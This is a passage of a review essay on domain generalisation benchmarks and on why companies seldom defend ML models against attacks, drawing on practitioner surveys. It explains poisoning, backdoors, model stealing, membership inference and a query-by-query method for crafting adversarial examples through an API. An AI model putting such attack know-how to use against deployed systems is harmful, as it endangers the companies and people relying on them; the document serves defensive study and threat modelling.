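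Suppose one hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for its sickest patients, and the machine leaves a mark on the image. A model could learn to predict illness from the mark. If a second hospital uses the same machine for everybody, an invariant method trained on data from both could learn to ignore the mark and rely on signs of the disease. It couldn't learn this from the first hospital's data alone. Another drawback, according to an argument cited in *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026), is that pushing too hard for invariance often discards features that help tell the classes apart.

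Other methods use data from the new domain. Domain adaptation adds unlabelled inputs from that domain to the training data. Test-time adaptation adjusts a released model as inputs arrive, for example by recalculating the averages the model uses to scale them. The table builds on comparisons by Tamang and colleagues and by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020).

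| Approach | Data it needs | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Labelled past cases | Live cases resemble past ones |
| Group DRO | Labelled past cases, sorted into groups | Live data are some mixture of those groups |
| Domain generalisation | Labelled cases from several domains | What those domains share also holds in the new one |
| Domain adaptation | The same, plus unlabelled cases from the new domain | The old relation between inputs and answers still largely applies |
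| Test-time adaptation | A trained model and live inputs | The inputs alone show how the model should change |
| Retraining | Recent labelled cases | The near future resembles the recent past |

Methods that learn from unlabelled live inputs can miss concept drift, as can the label-free accuracy estimates described earlier, because concept drift can leave the inputs unchanged. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) points out that adaptive methods for tabular data (data in rows and columns) usually need data from the new domain in advance. Many also assume a single jump from one domain to another, while a company's data may change a little every week.

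### Benchmarks on images, video and sound

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, then at Facebook, suspected that much of the reported progress in domain generalisation came from unequal comparisons. They built DomainBed, a test suite with seven image datasets and nine training methods, including ordinary training. They gave each method the same network design and the same search over 20 combinations of settings, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

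Ordinary training did as well as any other method. The PACS dataset contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. A model trains on three of these styles and is tested on the fourth. Ordinary training averaged 85.7% accuracy, against 84.5% for the best earlier published result. On the Office-Home dataset, it scored 67.5% against 65.5%.

The study also exposed a problem with how researchers choose a method's settings. If they keep whichever settings do best on the new domain, they have used information that a team won't have before release. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method is incomplete unless it comes with a way of choosing its settings.

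Later results were mostly similar. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists average accuracies on PACS of 85.5% for ordinary training, 84.4% for group DRO and 83.5% for invariant risk minimisation. CORAL, which matches the statistics of learned features across domains, reached 86.2%. In *ERM++* (2023), more carefully tuned ordinary training beat all the recent specialised methods on DomainBed. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) notes similar findings on other benchmarks, including WILDS, a 2021 collection of shifts that occur in real applications.

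These results are old for a fast-moving field, but a large comparison from May 2026 had similar results. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on data that combine video, sound, text or machine vibrations. They compared ordinary training with eight special methods and with a model trained directly on data from the new domain. In the table, the figures for actions come from video and sound together.

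| Task | Ordinary training | Best special method | Trained on the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in different kitchens | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults under new operating conditions | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment in video clips | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues describe the gains as marginal, which seems too harsh for the motors, where the best method gained more than eight points over ordinary training. But a team would have had to know which method to pick, because the one that came first on the kitchen videos came last on the motors, slightly behind ordinary training. Even the best method's gain on the motors was less than a third of the gain from training on the new domain. If a team can get labelled data from the new domain, that will probably help far more than a better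 method.

New methods still tend to report small improvements. *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) trained on photographs alone and averaged 65.3% on the other three styles in PACS, compared with 64.1% for the strongest earlier method. *Domain-Aware Pruning* cites a 2025 finding that the apparent success of larger pretrained models on new domains often comes from having seen similar data in training, so using them may not solve the problem.

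### Tabular data, and the value of newer cases

Tabular data matter more to many of the companies in this literature because fraud and credit models use them. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) tested 19 methods on 15 prediction tasks, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or a patient will be readmitted to hospital. None consistently beat boosted trees, a standard technique that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

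Some of the robust methods shrank the gap between accuracy on familiar and new domains, but they tended to do so by getting worse on the familiar ones. Suppose an ordinary model is right on 90% of familiar cases and 80% of new ones, while a robust model is right on 84% and 80%. The robust model has a gap of four points instead of ten, but it gets no more of the new cases right. Gardner and colleagues also found that models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually had higher accuracy on new data, which suggests that ordinary improvements to a model are a reasonable way to make it more robust.

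*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024) reports a similar result from WhyShift, another tabular benchmark. It covered 22 methods, and robustness techniques didn't consistently improve accuracy on shifted data.

Most academic datasets can't show how a model copes with change over time. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 commonly used datasets. They judged that 53 might contain drift over time, but only 15 had the dates needed to test for it. So they assembled eight industrial datasets, including four from live systems at a large technology company, and tested models on data collected later than the training data. Many recent designs lost the advantage they had shown on older benchmarks. Two methods meant to protect against shift also did no better than a plain neural network.

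*Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (Cai and Ye, 2025) used the same datasets to test how much recent data help. The usual procedure is to train a model on the oldest data and reserve the newest data available before release for validation (choosing among versions of the model), so the model never learns from the most recent cases. Training on cases closer to the test period improved performance when the validation and test data stayed the same. This is some of the most direct support for retraining in the research literature, although the study didn't compare retraining schedules.

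Old cases can mislead a model when the relation between inputs and answers changes, because a past case may look almost identical to a new one but have a different label. *TabDivER* (2026) studies this problem in models that look up similar past cases before making a prediction. Its remedy, picking a more varied set of past cases, had mixed results on six of the *TabReD* datasets. It raised one model's accuracy from 84.6% to 85.9% and lowered another's from 86.0% to 85.6%.

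These newer models, called tabular foundation models, train on many tables beforehand and can then make predictions for a new table from its labelled rows. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared three of them with eight traditional models on 142 datasets. The foundation models were competitive on datasets of up to 100,000 rows where the data change over time. But the traditional models did better on very large datasets and on groups missing from the training data, such as a new hospital.

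### An important exception

The clearest recent success for worst-case training is from October 2026. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) changed only 8,320 parameters (0.016%) of TabPFN, a tabular foundation model. These parameters help determine how much weight the model gives each labelled row when it makes a prediction. The method sorts the training cases into groups automatically, then uses group DRO to adjust the weights.

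In a simulation with two large groups and two small ones, rows from the same group received 23% of the weight for a typical small-group case before the adjustment and 56% after it. On five real datasets, average accuracy on the worst group rose from 47.9% to 72.6%. Adjusting the same numbers to minimise average loss gave 47.3%, so the gain came from the worst-case objective.

This is a much bigger improvement than in the other benchmarks, partly because the task is different. The groups in the test were already in the training data, and only their shares changed. Each group was also defined by both a personal attribute and the correct answer, such as women with high incomes. Worst-group accuracy therefore depends largely on how well the model handles the rarer answer, and a model can raise it just by giving that answer more often.

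Raising accuracy on the worst group could lower overall accuracy. Suppose 90% of cases have the common answer, and a model gets 98% of those right but only 45% of the rare ones. Its overall accuracy is 92.7%. If an adjustment changes these figures to 85% for common cases and 80% for rare ones, accuracy on the worst group rises by 35 points, but overall accuracy falls to 84.5%. That would be a good trade if missing a rare case does much more harm than other errors, and a bad one if all errors are equally harmful.

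The gains were also smaller when Kim and colleagues trained an income-prediction model on data from one US state and tested it on another. Worst-group accuracy rose from 64.2% to 68.3% with group DRO, and to 71.9% with a second worst-case method. When the model was trained and tested on data from Massachusetts, both methods lowered worst-group accuracy by several points. Still, the study is good evidence that worst-case training can help the groups on which a model performs badly, provided the data already includes examples of them.

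### How practitioners look for failures

Practitioners can only weigh these results if they know the methods exist and suspect that their data will shift. For *Faulty or Ready?* (2023), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners from 17 organisations, all with at least three years' experience in industry or the public sector. Each interview lasted about an hour and centred on an invented scenario in which an intern had used pictures from the web to build a model that tells blind people which room they are in. The intern had since left, and the participant had to decide whether the company could release the model.

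The researchers hid several faults in the scenario. The training pictures were bright, professional photographs of fancy rooms, but the users would be blind people photographing ordinary homes. Participants saw the model's test accuracy, a table showing which rooms it mistook for which others, and some example pictures. The researchers stressed that the pictures came from the web.

Only two participants, both very experienced, worried about this kind of natural shift. One pointed out that photographs taken on a phone in cloudy weather would be much darker. Several others said they weren't concerned about shift because they would try to get a representative training set. Among participants with moderate or extensive experience of computer vision, three-quarters didn't discuss looking for hidden failures until the interviewer prompted them.

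Most practitioners started by finding the rooms that the model confused most often, looking at some of those pictures and guessing at a cause. They then usually changed something, such as adding pictures or trying another network design, and retrained the model to see whether the score improved. They were therefore using retraining to diagnose the problem as well as to fix it. Only three tested a suspected cause directly, for example by covering part of a picture to see if the prediction changed.

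Participants used hardly any methods or tools from research. The exceptions were TensorBoard, which charts a model's progress during training, and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. Balayn and colleagues attribute this mainly to lack of awareness. None had been taught a procedure for handling failures, and they had learned mostly from colleagues and their own projects. But awareness may not be enough. When the researchers showed experienced participants explanation methods that were new to them, only about half could think of a use for them.

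Robust training wouldn't have solved the main problem in the scenario. A method such as group DRO can give more weight to dark, badly framed photographs only if the training set contains some. Some participants planned to collect representative pictures, which was the right remedy, but most didn't notice that the existing pictures were unrepresentative, and no method could help them until they recognised the shift.

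Researchers had also paid little attention to the people who were supposed to use their methods. Tocchetti and colleagues included terms such as "human-in-the-loop" and "human knowledge" in their literature search but still named the absence of human-centred work as a major gap. They called for studies of how practitioners handle robustness day to day. Agathe Balayn and Jie Yang worked on both this survey and the interview study, so the two are not fully independent evidence for that criticism.

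### Which explanations have evidence behind them?

The benchmarks are good evidence that many special methods bring small or unreliable gains, which would be a sound reason not to use them. But no study described here shows that practitioners read those benchmarks and decided against the methods. The interviews give more direct evidence that practitioners lack knowledge and training, though the sample was small and worked on computer vision before release. Engineers who maintain fraud models may have different reasons.

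The objection that shifts are hard to predict is also well supported. In the 2026 comparison by Dong and colleagues, the best method changed with the task, so a team would need to know what kind of change was coming before it could choose well. Many engineers in the earlier interviews worried more about missing or corrupted data than about slow natural change. Training a model to cope with any mixture of customers doesn't specifically protect it against a failed table join that sets half its inputs to zero.

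Some evidence suggests that research and industry measure different things. Bayram and Ahmed warn that accuracy may not reflect how well a whole application works. The engineers described earlier judged their models by clicks, cancellations or subscriptions. In the room-recognition study, one participant wanted to ask what "the business" would be happy with before deciding whether the model was good enough. A robust method that makes eight more errors per thousand today would be hard to defend on any of these measures until a shift occurs. But nobody in these studies described rejecting a robust method for that reason.

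Computing time is the explanation with the least evidence. It could matter when a method needs a lot of tuning. One engineer's model took three to four hours to train, so trying 20 combinations of settings, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did, would take 60 to 80 hours if run one after another. A team that retrains several times a day couldn't repeat that search each time. But some newer methods are much faster. The group DRO method that Kim and colleagues tested took about 24 seconds per result, including choosing the settings, compared with 214 seconds for ordinary retraining of the whole foundation model.

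### When retraining comes too late

Researchers can reply that retraining works only after a model has made mistakes and somebody knows the right answers. How much this matters depends on how long the correct labels take to arrive. Suppose models A and B from the earlier example handle 10,000 cases a day, and the second group's share jumps overnight from 10% to 40%. Model A then makes 1,500 errors a day and model B makes 1,220. If labels take 14 days to arrive and a retrained model would then do as well as B, choosing B from the start avoids 280 × 14 = 3,920 errors.

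Before the jump, however, B makes 80 more errors a day than A, which outweighs its later advantage if the jump comes more than 49 days after release. If labels take 90 days to arrive, the minimum wait in the lending example, B avoids 25,200 errors after the jump and is worth choosing if the jump comes within 315 days of release. Worst-case training is therefore much easier to justify for loans than for a product where users reveal the right answer within minutes.

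The team might not have to choose in advance if it can count the two groups without labels. It could run A and switch to B when the second group's share passes one sixth. This would avoid most of the drawbacks of both choices, as long as each model's accuracy within each group stays the same. It wouldn't work if the team didn't know which groups mattered or couldn't identify them from the inputs.

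The reply is strongest when early mistakes do serious harm, as they can in a hospital, or when approving a replacement model takes months. It is also strong when a model is first used somewhere new, because there are no local cases to retrain on yet. In the study by Gardner and colleagues, a model that predicted whether pupils would answer their next question correctly was about 34 percentage points less accurate at new schools. But methods designed for new domains didn't reliably do better than ordinary ones in that study.

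Motor faults are a more promising case for special methods. A factory may not get labelled examples of faults under a new operating condition until some motors have failed. The best special method in the 2026 comparison raised accuracy on motor faults from 70% to 78%. A factory could use such a method at first, then retrain once it had collected its own examples.

A team can also combine the two approaches by applying a worst-case objective each time it retrains on new data. A simpler first step is to report accuracy for each important group whenever the team compares a new model with the current one. In the example, the team would see that A, despite its higher average, had 70% accuracy on the second group, and could decide whether that was acceptable before the group grew.

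## Why are so few systems defended against attacks on the model?

Researchers have developed defences against people who try to fool, corrupt or copy a model, but practitioners seldom use them, just as they seldom use the previous section's methods for coping with natural change. Studies of practitioners from 2020 to 2026 partly support the common explanation that machine-learning engineers don't know about such attacks, but many of the engineers studied had heard of them and still had no defence.

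For most of the attacks in these studies, apart from poisoning and adversarial examples, the attacker only needs to send inputs to a model and read its answers. In model stealing, the attacker collects enough answers to train a copy. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data, for example because the model is unusually confident about records it was trained on. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs information about the training data from the model's answers. A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the model behaves normally until an input contains a pattern the attacker chose, and then gives the answer the attacker wants.

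Passwords and encryption don't stop an attack that arrives as an ordinary request, so a defence has to change the model or watch how people use it. The best-known defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training. For each training case, the algorithm looks for the altered input x′ within a distance ε of the original that does the most damage, then adjusts the model to do better on it:

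minimise over f: (1/n) × [max L(f(x₁′), y₁) + … + max L(f(xₙ′), yₙ)]

The search makes training much slower. If it takes ten steps, each about as much work as an ordinary training step, training takes about eleven times as long. A model that normally trains in four hours would then take about 44 hours.

### What practitioners know

In the earliest of these studies, *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. Most of the organisations worked in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and government, where one would expect close attention to security.

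All 28 said the security of their AI systems mattered to their business. But only five had a working knowledge of attacks on models, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst worried mostly about malware and targeted phishing emails, and said attacks on models looked "futuristic".

The paper reports in its introduction that 25 of 28 organisations lacked the right tools to protect their models, but gives the figure as 22 of 25 in its results. The larger figure probably includes three government organisations that gave no usable answer. The two shares are nearly the same, at 89% and 88%, but only 22 of the 28 organisations, or 79%, clearly said they lacked tools.

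The researchers also asked each organisation which attack would affect it most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model stealing and only two chose adversarial examples. The counts for all the attacks add up to 29, so at least one is slightly off. Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning came first because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and soon began posting offensive messages. A financial-technology company mentioned Tay when explaining its worry about its own recommendations. No organisation chose adversarial examples in the physical world, such as altered road signs, perhaps because none of them made cars or drones.

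Some organisations thought somebody else had already dealt with the problem, so they wouldn't have seen their own lack of defences as a gap. Many security analysts expected popular machine-learning libraries to resist attacks by default, because large companies had released them. Ten of the 28 organisations rented models from a cloud provider, and they tended to expect the provider to secure those models.

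Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) surveyed individual practitioners online between July and October 2020 for *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*. Of the 1,471 people who opened the link, 94 completed the questionnaire, and 83 remained after the researchers removed students. They asked about four attacks, briefly explaining each so that people who knew it by another name could recognise it. Even so, 24% had never heard of any of the four.

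Most respondents (65%) said that securing models was important or very important, but they knew no more about it than the others. The correlation between perceived importance and awareness was 0.07, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Awareness had a correlation of 0.36 with years of machine-learning experience, while level of education and company size had no detectable effect. Only 30% of respondents had learned anything about the subject at university.

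Up to half of respondents had used general protections such as access control and data cleaning. Few had used adversarial training or the software libraries that researchers have built for testing and protecting models. For each attack, 10% to 20% of respondents said they had "implemented" something, but this result is hard to interpret. Respondents were asked about measures to prevent the attack, but the paper's discussion treats their answers as referring to carrying out the attack as a test.

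Awareness among practitioners in general may be even lower than the survey found. Participants were unpaid, and the introduction said that the survey was about security and privacy, so people who were already interested had more reason to finish it. However, the remark in the paper's title is less alarming in context, because the respondent who had "never thought about" securing models explained that the models were mainly for research and not for production.

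### Why attacks seem irrelevant

*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) studied how practitioners imagine an attack. The researchers interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees, for an average of 40 minutes each. The paper dates the interviews to 2019 but says the pandemic forced them online, so the year is probably wrong. Each participant drew the pipeline of a real project on a shared whiteboard and marked where somebody might attack it. The researchers then described several specific attacks and asked how each would work on that system.

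A third of the participants didn't mention attacks on models until the researchers asked. Many confused these attacks with ordinary computer security problems. One discussed altered inputs but then said that the attacker would need to know "which keys we use". Another thought a backdoor could get into a model only through a tampered Python module. Stolen keys and tampered modules are real threats, but a team could protect itself against both and still be vulnerable to a customer who attacks the model using ordinary access.

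Participants also thought about the whole workflow, while researchers usually study one model on its own. Eleven of the 15 described their project as a series of steps, and six pointed out that it used machine learning in several places. Considering the whole workflow helps in judging risk, because a weakness that a researcher finds in the model may be hard to exploit in the full system, and an earlier step may be easier to attack. For example, someone who wants a fraudulent claim approved has to get past the rules and human checks as well as the model.

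Some teams had defences without realising it. Eight participants described practices that make attacks on models harder, such as having a person check the data or retraining the model, but most had adopted them for other reasons. A survey with questions only about "defences" could miss these practices. Accidental protection is easy to lose. If a company automates a manual data check to save money, nobody may notice that the check was also keeping out poisoned data.

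Seven of the 15 practitioners doubted that anyone had the motive or ability to attack their models. One, who worked in medicine, couldn't see what anyone would gain by fooling the model. Four thought dealing with attacks was the job of a client or another team. Nine believed they already had something that would work as a defence, but the researchers didn't test whether it would.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a larger survey, asked practitioners to explain such judgements in their own words. It collected 139 responses through personal contacts and online communities, about a quarter of them from academics with no industry experience. Respondents read a two-sentence description of each attack, without its name, and wrote why it was or wasn't relevant to them. The table shows how often three reasons appeared in explanations of why an attack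 was irrelevant.

| Attack | Explanations | Attacker has no access | Doesn't apply to this use | Attacker unlikely to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 51 | 14 | 9 | 8 |
| Adversarial examples | 49 | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Membership inference | 45 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Model stealing | 40 | 7 | 13 | 3 |

Many of these reasons made sense. One respondent's organisation trained its models only on data from its own clinical studies, so outsiders had little chance to poison them. Nine people said that membership inference didn't matter because their training data weren't sensitive, and three said their models changed too often to be worth stealing. Others were mistaken. Five people dismissed adversarial examples by saying that their training data were safe, although this attack doesn't alter the training data.

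Survey respondents also reported which of seven general precautions their organisations had, such as documentation, fail-safe plans and procedures for responding to incidents. They reported more precautions if somebody had already got around one of their organisation's AI systems, if they expected an attack, if their organisation had used machine learning for longer, or if they said they knew about attacks on models. The size of the organisation made no detectable difference.

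We could expect this result whether organisations responded sensibly to risk or did nothing until they had been attacked. Knowledge may lead people to take precautions, or an attack may lead them to learn more and take precautions. The precautions were also general ones, so the result doesn't show that any of these organisations had made their models harder to attack.

Practitioners also had other security problems to worry about. When the researchers asked about pressing security challenges before naming any attack, respondents mentioned ordinary problems such as access control 35 times and attacks on models 21 times. Only 17% of respondents thought an attack on their AI systems within a year was likely or very likely, and half thought it unlikely or very unlikely.

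### Do engineers simply not know?

*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) examined why practitioners don't build defences. The researchers recruited 21 data scientists and data engineers through Upwork, a freelancing website, and paid each $89 for an interview that lasted 80 minutes on average. Participants lived on five continents and worked on projects such as sales forecasts, speech recognition and advertising. The advertisement didn't mention security, so it was less likely to attract people especially interested in security. The interviewers first asked about participants' training, projects and teams, to see whether security came up. They then asked what participants knew about attacks on models, and defined these attacks only after hearing the answer.

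Nearly half of the 21 participants didn't know about such attacks, and 20 had not implemented a defence. So at least ten people knew something about the attacks but had not built a defence. The earlier studies found a similar gap, although they measured knowledge and action in different ways.

| Study | Knew about attacks on models | Had done something about them |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 5 of 28 organisations had working knowledge | 3 of the 25 that answered secured their models |
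| Boenisch and colleagues | 76% had heard of at least one of four attacks | Few had used defences designed for models |
| Bieringer and colleagues | 10 of 15 raised the subject unprompted | 8 of 15 had a mitigation, often by accident |
| Mink and colleagues | Just over half | 1 of 21 |

Ignorance of attacks can't be the whole explanation, then, but people who have heard of an attack may not know how to stop it. Three participants in the 2023 study had studied attacks on models at university. Each could name at least one threat to real systems, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms. Some other participants confused adversarial machine learning with generative adversarial networks, an unrelated technique for producing realistic images.

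Once the interviewer had explained the attacks, some engineers immediately wanted to learn more. Others still thought the subject had nothing to do with them, and one called computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields". Better information would probably help the first group, but the second would need another reason to act.

### What engineers learn at work

Machine learning changes too fast for anyone to keep up with all of it. Participants mostly learned what a project, a degree or a compliance course required, which rarely included attacks on models. Only one remembered an assignment that took such attacks into account. This participant worked on military intelligence, where enemies have an obvious reason to interfere, and had colleagues who specialised in machine-learning security. Even there, clients often didn't ask for protection, and the team had to persuade data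 suppliers that the attacks were real.

Other participants had taken security courses, but these covered topics like passwords and phishing. Clients sometimes asked for security certificates, which gave engineers a reason to study. In 2023, Mink and colleagues knew of no certificate covering attacks on models, so clients concerned about such attacks had no standard certificate to ask for. Companies also held lunchtime talks and paid for staff to attend conferences, but no participant had come across the subject there.

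Several participants had heard of attacks only by chance, on podcasts or social media. These sources tended to describe how an attack works but not how to stop it. Research papers have the details, but many engineers find them hard to read. The participant from military intelligence estimated that about one practitioner in ten could follow them. Even engineers who understood a paper often had trouble reproducing its results or using the method in a real system.

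None of the 21 interviewees knew of a tool for protecting models, although free ones existed. Several said they would look first in the software they already used, such as a popular library or their cloud provider's functions. Putting defences there would save engineers from searching for them. Kumar and colleagues found security analysts who assumed that popular libraries were already secure, and building in defences would make that assumption somewhat more accurate.

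### Why teams misjudge the risk

Only one of the 21 participants had tested a model against attacks before release, and none monitored a live model for attacks. Their usual metrics, such as accuracy and F1, measure how well a model does on ordinary cases. One participant offered colleagues a treat if they could break the model. That can reveal strange failures, but people typing in odd inputs are unlikely to find the failures an attacker could find with an automated search.

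Drift monitoring might catch some attacks, such as large-scale poisoning, which could show up when one participant's team compared current data with data from a month earlier. But if an attacker adds 50 crafted payments to a day's 100,000, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic can change by at most 0.0005. The alarm threshold in the earlier example was about 0.006, so all 50 frauds could succeed without setting it off.

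Some teams had considered an attack but misunderstood what it requires. One participant worked at a company whose clients used its models through an API, an interface that lets other programs send inputs and receive answers. This person thought adversarial examples were possible only if somebody broke into the company's internal systems. But a client could create one without breaking in, by sending many queries through the API. The client would change one detail of the input at a time and keep each change that moved the answer in the right direction, until the model made the desired mistake.

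Another participant worked on a bank's models, which were trained on sensitive financial data and which clients could query. The participant wasn't worried, because the security team would be the "first line of defense". That team might well keep intruders out of the database, but it wouldn't necessarily notice a legitimate client using a model's answers to work out what was in the training data.

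These are two of the clearest cases of a false belief leaving a system exposed. In both, the engineer knew the system well but misunderstood the attack. A security specialist might have made the opposite mistake, and engineers and security specialists rarely talked. Many participants had no contact with their company's security team, and some didn't know who was responsible for protecting the model or thought it was somebody else's job.

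### What a defence costs

Even a well-informed engineer may not get permission to build a defence. Participants described projects with no spare time and managers who cared more about other goals. The participant from military intelligence thought adequate protection would take three or four specialists and could cost millions of dollars a year. In the interviews by Bieringer and colleagues, 13 of the 14 people who answered said performance was among their company's goals for machine learning, and only six said security was.

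A defence can also make the model less accurate. One participant said that a bank wouldn't accept this because it would lose money. Another thought customers would accept lower accuracy if an attack could ruin the whole project. Both could be right, depending on the risk. Let p be the chance of a serious attack in a year, L the loss it would cause, r the share of that loss the defence would prevent, and C the yearly cost of the defence. The defence is worth building if

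p × r × L > C

Suppose a model makes 10,000 predictions a day and a defence lowers its accuracy by one percentage point. The model then makes 100 more errors a day, or 36,500 a year. If each error costs $5, the defence costs $182,500 a year, plus the cost of building and maintaining it. Even without that extra cost, a defence that would prevent 80% of a $2 million loss is worth having only if the chance of an attack is above 11% a year. For a $20 million loss, the chance would need to be only a little over 1%.

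Few companies could estimate p with any confidence, and r is nearly as hard. Mink and colleagues explain that many early defences failed once attackers took them into account. Later ones can guarantee a prediction against changes up to a certain size, but they often reduce accuracy or require a larger model. Because today's defences may not last, the researchers don't recommend a particular one. They advise companies to start with lightweight monitoring, put somebody in charge of the risk, and encourage staff who take an interest in security.

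This advice probably suits most companies better than immediately trying to make every model resistant to attack. Monitoring doesn't change the model's accuracy, and its results would help a team with the calculation above. However, logging users' queries can create privacy risks.

### What has changed since 2023

The most direct recent comparison, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), is small. It covers an online survey of 12 professionals and a separate study of 15 university students. The researchers recruited some of the professionals at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and others through their university's alumni network. Nine of the 12 had worked in security, so the group wasn't typical of machine-learning engineers.

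Their answers resembled those in the earlier studies. When asked about attacks on neural networks, five of eight chose poisoning as the best description of what an attacker might do, and two chose altered inputs. About two-thirds expected security measures to affect accuracy more than speed or overall performance. Those who followed security news mostly got it from social media. Five of the 12 had encountered security weaknesses in machine-learning projects they had worked on.

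In a 2026 paper, Kakkad and colleagues conclude that people with a background in security were more concerned about attacks, while a background in machine learning made no difference. Their data are too limited to support this. The p-value (the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if there were none) was 0.035 for work experience in security. For work experience in machine learning it was 0.056, which is only slightly weaker evidence, and just two of the 12 participants had no such experience. By contrast, in a survey of 139 people by Grosse and colleagues, those who said they knew more about machine learning were more concerned about adversarial examples and membership inference. Kakkad and colleagues also describe the study by Boenisch and colleagues as interviews with 72 people, but it was an online survey of 83.

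The students tried two exercises like those used in security courses, in which participants solve a puzzle to reveal a hidden code. In one, they had to poison the data of a bakery's chatbot until it misclassified a type of cookie. Afterwards, more of them agreed that such exercises were a good way to learn about machine learning, and more saw a connection between machine learning and security. Exercises like these would give engineers the practical material that participants in the 2023 interviews lacked. But nearly all the students had done security puzzles before, and the study didn't cover whether anyone later built a defence.

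Customers' interest in security may be growing faster than protection. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reports interviews with 15 people in industry, some of whom thought security wasn't keeping up with the technology. One company's customers had begun to ask more about security, but its model and security systems hadn't changed. Three of the 15 said their existing security measures made at least part of their AI more robust. This may be true of threats such as tampering with stored data, but the participant at the bank believed it too.

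The clearest change is in red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses before somebody else does. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues wrote that Facebook had been the first company to set up a red team for AI and that other organisations had yet to explore the idea. *Organization Matters* (2025) uses interviews with people who do red teaming in companies and universities to study how organisations shape the work. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) adds 40- to 60-minute interviews with 22 practitioners.

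There are now enough of these specialists to study, but interviews with them can't show how many companies employ any. Many in the 2025 study were university researchers, and companies often keep their own red teaming confidential. The work also centres on generative AI and includes testing whether a system will produce harmful content, so it may do little to protect a bank's fraud model or a factory's fault detector.

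### Neglect or sensible priorities?

There is good evidence that many teams have bigger problems than attacks on the model, so the lack of defences may be a reasonable decision rather than negligence. Practitioners worry more about phishing, stolen passwords and poor access control, and ordinary security measures are better tested than defences for models. Several participants in the 2023 interviews forecast sales or finances from internal or client data. If outsiders can neither change the data nor query the model, an expensive defence against adversarial examples would probably waste money.

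But most teams in that study hadn't made such a decision. Nearly all had released models without testing them against attacks, and many of the engineers had never heard of attacks on models or thought somebody else was dealing with them. The team forecasting sales may have been right not to build a defence, but only by luck. The bank had no defence either, although its clients could query a model trained on sensitive records.

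Waiting for an attack before acting is also risky, because a team that doesn't monitor for attacks may not notice one and could take the lack of known incidents as evidence that its system is safe.

Writing a threat model is much cheaper than building a defence. A threat model is a statement of who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can change. For a simple system, an engineer and a security specialist could draft one in an afternoon. The company with the API would have had to write down that its clients can send inputs and read the answers, and the specialist could then have explained that an attacker needs nothing more to create adversarial examples. High costs and uncertain benefits are good reasons for many companies not to build a defence, but they don't justify skipping the threat model.

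## Does research on attacks study the attacks that companies face?

In the standard threat model for research on attacks, the attacker often knows everything about the machine-learning model but may make only tiny changes to its inputs. In industry accounts, real attackers mostly know little about the model and change whatever they like. Research using the standard threat model has still exposed a serious weakness in Gmail's malware filter, and nobody has good records of how often such attacks happen.

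### The attacker who makes small changes

In the standard setting, the attacker starts from an input x that the model gets right, and the altered version x′ has to stay close to it. The most common rule limits the change to each number in the input:

|x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every feature j

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) gives 8/255 as the standard limit on how much an attacker can change an image in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker can shift each one by up to eight steps. A person would barely notice the change, so the correct answer stays the same and any new prediction is a mistake.

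Adversarial training, the defence from the previous section, is called a min-max problem because it looks for the model with the smallest loss against the most damaging allowed changes. In the earlier ten-step example, searching for those changes made training take about eleven times as long.

The added cost of adversarial training affects how often a team can afford to retrain. In the earlier example, each retraining cost $200 and the daily loss from errors grew by $4 a day, so the best interval was 10 days. If computing is the whole cost and adversarial training raises it to $2,200, the best interval becomes √(2 × 2,200/4), or about 33 days, and the average cost rises from $40 to $133 a day. The team would be slower to adapt the model to natural changes, even though the model would be more robust to small deliberate ones.

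Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Suppose a fraud model has one strong clue that an attacker can't alter, which alone gives the right answer 90% of the time. Adding many faint clues raises that to 97%, but an attacker can shift each of them by ε so that they all indicate the wrong answer. A model trained in the ordinary way uses the faint clues and reaches 97% when no one attacks it. Adversarial training teaches the model to ignore them, so it gets 90% right whether or not anyone attacks it. The actual loss in accuracy depends on the data, the model and the size of ε.

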